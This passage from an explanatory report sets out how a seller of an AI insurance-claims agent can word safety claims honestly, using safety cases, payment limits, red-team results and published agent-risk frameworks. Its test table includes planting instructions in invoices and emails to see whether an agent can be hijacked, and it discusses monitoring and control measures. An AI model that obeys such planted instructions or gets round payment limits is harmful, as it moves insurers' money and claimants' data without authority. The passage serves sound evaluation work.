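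No 2026 case seems to involve a claim that an agent was tested for safety, so nobody can say exactly what evidence a regulator would expect. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) warned that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing. The best hint is the Workado order, which requires the company's evidence to be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". Within a day of making a claim about a detector's performance, the company must also post a description of that evidence on its web pages about the product. Sellers of agents could do the same without an order.

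### Six steps for writing a claim

A seller can avoid most of these problems by writing the claim in this order:

1. Name the harm.
2. Name the system under test.
3. State the test and its result, with the uncertainty.
4. State what nobody has tested.
5. Say what would make the result void.
6. Name who may rely on the claim, and for what decision.

The harm comes first because a writer who starts with a good result will be tempted to choose whichever harm fits it. The harm should be specific enough for a claims handler to recognize in a file. "A payment above $500" and "a payment for damage that the policy excludes" are specific enough, but "unsafe behavior" is not. Each harm needs its own result, since an agent that never makes the first kind of payment may often make the second.

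The description of the tested system should let a reader check whether two results are about the same product. In the seller's file, only the red-team report has a version number, 2.3. Until the seller confirms that the 300 simulated claims also used version 2.3, nobody should combine the two results in one sentence as if they described the same product.

For the result, the writer should give the number of trials, who ran them, who or what scored them, and how high the true failure rate could be. The writer should also say whether the agent had a chance to fail. If the payment software blocked every sum above $500 during the simulation, the agent couldn't have made such a payment however badly it behaved, and "no payment above $500" would be a result about the software.

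Step four could produce an endless list, because no set of tests covers everything. Ferguson's reasoning suggests listing only the untested failures that a reasonable buyer would expect "safe" to rule out. For a claims agent, these would surely include rejecting valid claims and leaking medical records. If the testers used only the chat window, the list should also include any other route by which information reaches the agent, such as email.

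A result should become void when someone changes part of the tested system. It also needs an expiry date, because the agent's notes may change and claimants may learn new tricks even if nobody changes the product. Six months would be somewhat arbitrary, but an insurer can shorten the period after seeing how quickly the agent's record changes.

The last step matters because the same evidence can be good enough for one decision and far too weak for another. According to the agreement quoted in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces' products "are meant to be relied on by physicians" and other medical staff in treating patients. An error rate that would be acceptable for drafting a newsletter might be unacceptable for that use. The seller's 300 simulated claims may justify a trial in which staff approve every payment,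 but they don't justify telling claimants that the agent will treat them fairly.

### Safety cases

Companies in dangerous industries connect evidence to a claim more formally, using a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

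Suppose the insurer plans a trial on 1,000 claims. A small safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the agent's payments in the trial cannot cost the insurer more than $500,000.
- **Argument:** the agent can make at most one payment per claim and at most $500 per payment, and 1,000 × $500 = $500,000.
- **Evidence:** the insurer sent the payment system a $501 payment and a second payment for the same claim, and the system refused both.

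This case is fairly strong because it would hold even if the agent approved every claim it saw. Another strength is that critics can easily challenge it. One might ask whether another tool can issue refunds, or whether the agent could open a second claim for the same kitchen. Another might accept the $500,000 figure but object that leaked medical records could cost far more. The insurer would need more evidence to answer the first critic and a separate safety case to answer the second.

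The main weakness of safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to collect reassuring evidence and stop when they have enough. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the fire risk. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

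Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe rather than that it is safe. The insurer could ask someone who gains nothing from the purchase, perhaps an experienced fraud investigator, for the three most likely ways the claim could be false. The safety case isn't finished if nobody has tested the investigator's first idea.

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and a required review, both before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release.

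Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a proposal to make companies halt development if outside auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. Westover doubts that this would stop dangerous models, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

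A claims agent is a much easier subject than the models that worry Westover, because the insurer can count bad payments, limit their size and recover some of the money. The point about pressure still applies, though, because the seller wants the contract and the manager who chose the agent wants the project to succeed. The seller may also have no obligation to write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the developers of the most capable models but not for companies that build products on those models.

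### The seller's claim, rewritten

Suppose the seller confirms that the 300 simulated claims and the 1,000 safety prompts both used version 2.3, that its program looked only for payments above $500, and that the agent had a real chance to make one. The six items would then support a statement like this:

> In the seller's own test, version 2.3 of the claims agent made no payment above $500 in 300 simulated claims. If real claims are similar, it could still make such a payment in up to about 1% of them. A model judge, whose error rate we do not know, passed 97% of the agent's answers to 1,000 safety prompts. Three security specialists, one from outside the company, attacked the agent through its chat window for two weeks, and no finding rated critical is still open. The seller has reported no tests of wrongly rejected claims, emailed documents, or smaller payments that the policy excludes.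 These results expire after six months, or sooner if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions. They can help an insurer decide whether to start a trial in which staff approve every payment.

The revised claim omits "independently" because only one of the three red-teamers came from outside the company, and the seller ran the other tests itself. The word "safety" now appears only in the name of a set of prompts.

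The statement also leaves out half of the file. The fairness report and the feature-importance chart describe the fraud model, so they belong in a separate statement about that model. The fairness report would support a sentence such as "the model cleared 90% of claims in group A and 88% in group B, but these rates don't show whether it wrongly flags honest claimants equally often in both groups". The chart would support even less, because it lists influential inputs and doesn't report a test result. The certificate could support a sentence about the seller's management or controls once the insurer knows what kind of certificate it is and what it covers.

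The marketing department can shorten a paragraph like this for a banner to "No payment above $500 in 300 simulated claims, in our own tests", with a link to the rest. This is less impressive than "independently tested for safety", but the seller can back it up, and everyone at the company will give the same answer to a customer who asks what it means.

### What the insurer still has to test

The rewritten statement gives the insurer a list of gaps, and the table turns them into tests. The last column shows the results that would rule out letting the agent pay claims unsupervised. The limits are examples, and the insurer should set its own before it sees any results, because almost any result can seem acceptable after months of work on a project.

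| What is still unknown | Test | Result that would stop unsupervised payments |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent reject valid claims? | Run 300 past claims that staff rightly paid | It rejects more than staff do on similar claims |
| Does it pay for excluded damage? | Run 100 past claims that staff rightly refused, all under $500 | It pays more than 2 |
| Can a document take control of it? | Plant instructions in invoices, photos and emails | Any planted instruction moves money or data |
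| Does it leak private records? | Ask for whole files as well as single details | Any leak |
| Can payments get around the limit? | Send split and repeated payments directly to the payment system | Any gets through |
| Does the fraud model make more mistakes about some groups? | Investigate a random sample of cleared claims as well as flagged ones | A gap that the insurer couldn't justify to a customer |
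| Do reviewers notice mistakes? | Add 50 faulty claims to their normal work in a test system | They miss more than 10 |

Passing all seven would still leave uncertainty. For instance, if the agent paid none of the 100 excluded claims, it might still pay up to about 3% of such claims in real use. The insurer would have to decide whether it could afford that rate, which depends on the number and size of the excluded claims it receives.

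### Two published frameworks

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research. Its companion report, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include giving an agent as few permissions as possible and keeping people able to oversee it.

The companion report supports much of the six-step procedure. Under the report's principle of "validated deployment", the tests and the conditions for release should match how independently an agent works, how sensitive its field is and what it can do. The report also calls for evaluating the agent's behavior, not just the model's abilities. Model developers should announce material changes, such as further training, and deployers should then renew the agent's credentials.

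It describes who does the work more clearly than the procedure does. An agent's developer builds the test environments, the deployer decides what result is good enough and how much freedom to allow, and outside evaluators check the agent in realistic conditions. In the insurance case, these would be the seller, the insurer and a testing firm. The phrase "independently tested for safety" doesn't separate the three roles, since the insurer hasn't yet decided what "safe" requires.

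The companion report also goes further on what happens after release. Because an agent with a memory can change after approval, Bengio and colleagues want continuous monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, and saved copies of its memory so that staff can undo a bad change. The report gives the example of guidance from Amazon's cloud business, under which a system automatically loses some of its autonomy when it detects a security problem. For the insurer, the payment limit could drop to zero after a suspected leak, which is a much stronger safeguard than a written claim with an expiry date.

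Some of the ten principles are more mature than others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages. Many of their examples come from what developers have published about their own products. The companion report is therefore a better guide to what careful companies try to do than to which practices work.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, takes a different approach and reduces the release decision to a score. The ProofAgent Index rates an agent from 0 to 100 on its behavior in tests ($E$), the quality of its instructions and other context ($Q$), its compliance with rules ($C$) and the company's governance of it ($G$). With equal weights, the score before any penalty is the geometric mean:

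$$\text{score} = (E \times Q \times C \times G)^{1/4}$$

A geometric mean falls faster than an ordinary average when one of the numbers is low, so good paperwork can't fully make up for bad behavior, though it can still make up for a lot. In Bousetouane's experiment, one healthcare agent scored 52 for behavior and 92, 92 and 93 on its other three scores. A finance agent scored 96 for behavior and between 72 and 79 on the others. Both got an overall score of 80 and the label "ready with caveats". On new test cases, the healthcare agent failed and the finance agent passed.

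Bousetouane reports that the index ranked failing agents below passing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the experiment had only 12 configurations, and six of the eight that failed had deliberately weak instructions and controls, which made them easy to spot. Two of the three agents labeled "ready with caveats" failed. The final exam had only ten turns per configuration, and even ten turns without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the index.

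The insurer could adopt two of the index's rules without using its score. The first blocks a release because of certain findings, such as a critical safety failure, whatever the other results are. The second blocks a release when evidence is missing, so a seller can't benefit from leaving a test out. The six-step procedure doesn't block anything by itself, because a manager can read an accurate list of untested harms and buy the agent anyway. The last column of the insurer's table is meant to add such a block.

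### Does any of this change how people read results?

Researchers have proposed many ways to help people read AI test results, but have rarely tested whether these methods work. The best evidence that stating results plainly helps readers comes from medicine. In 2009, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomized trials of a "drug facts box", a short table of a drug's benefits and side effects. In one trial, ordinary readers compared two heartburn drugs, and 68% of those who saw the boxes chose the better one, compared with 31% of those who saw the standard text from the advertisements. However, the boxes summarized clinical trials. If an AI test is poor, a clear table of its results might only make them more convincing.

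There is some direct evidence that documentation helps. In 2021, Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also got a datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for. Those eleven opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. But these engineers were working with the data themselves. The practitioners who tried fairness toolkits mostly skipped the documentation and went to the example code, and a buyer in a hurry may also skip it.

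In the toolkit studies, users often didn't notice warnings. Interfaces that force people to pause look more promising. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs, which made participants decide for themselves before seeing an AI system's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a seller who chooses a reporting format by asking customers what they like could choose the least effective one.

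The insurer can still use the idea by having each staff member write down, before opening the seller's file, what results would justify letting the agent pay claims without approval. Staff would then judge the actual results against their own standard instead of the seller's. This takes ten minutes, though nobody seems to have tested it with agent safety reports.

The evidence for checklists is mostly about what people want from them. In 2020, Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that a checklist could turn informal habits into a regular process and support people who were already raising concerns. They also warned that its success would depend on the organization's culture, and that a checklist that ignores practitioners' needs may be misused. They didn't measure whether teams that used the checklist built fairer products. The six steps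 could also be misused, since a seller could fill in every line but list only gaps that sound harmless.

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these remedies leads buyers to choose safer agents or set more sensible payment limits. It is also unclear whether the benefits last, since a forced pause may work in a one-hour experiment but by the third month people may click through it without thinking.

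Testing the statement on a few readers would at least show whether they understand it. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a sentence, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will do so. The insurer could show the rewritten statement to five claims handlers who haven't seen the file and ask whether the agent may pay a claim tonight with nobody checking. If anyone answers yes, the insurer should rewrite the statement and try it on five new people, since the first five now know the answer.
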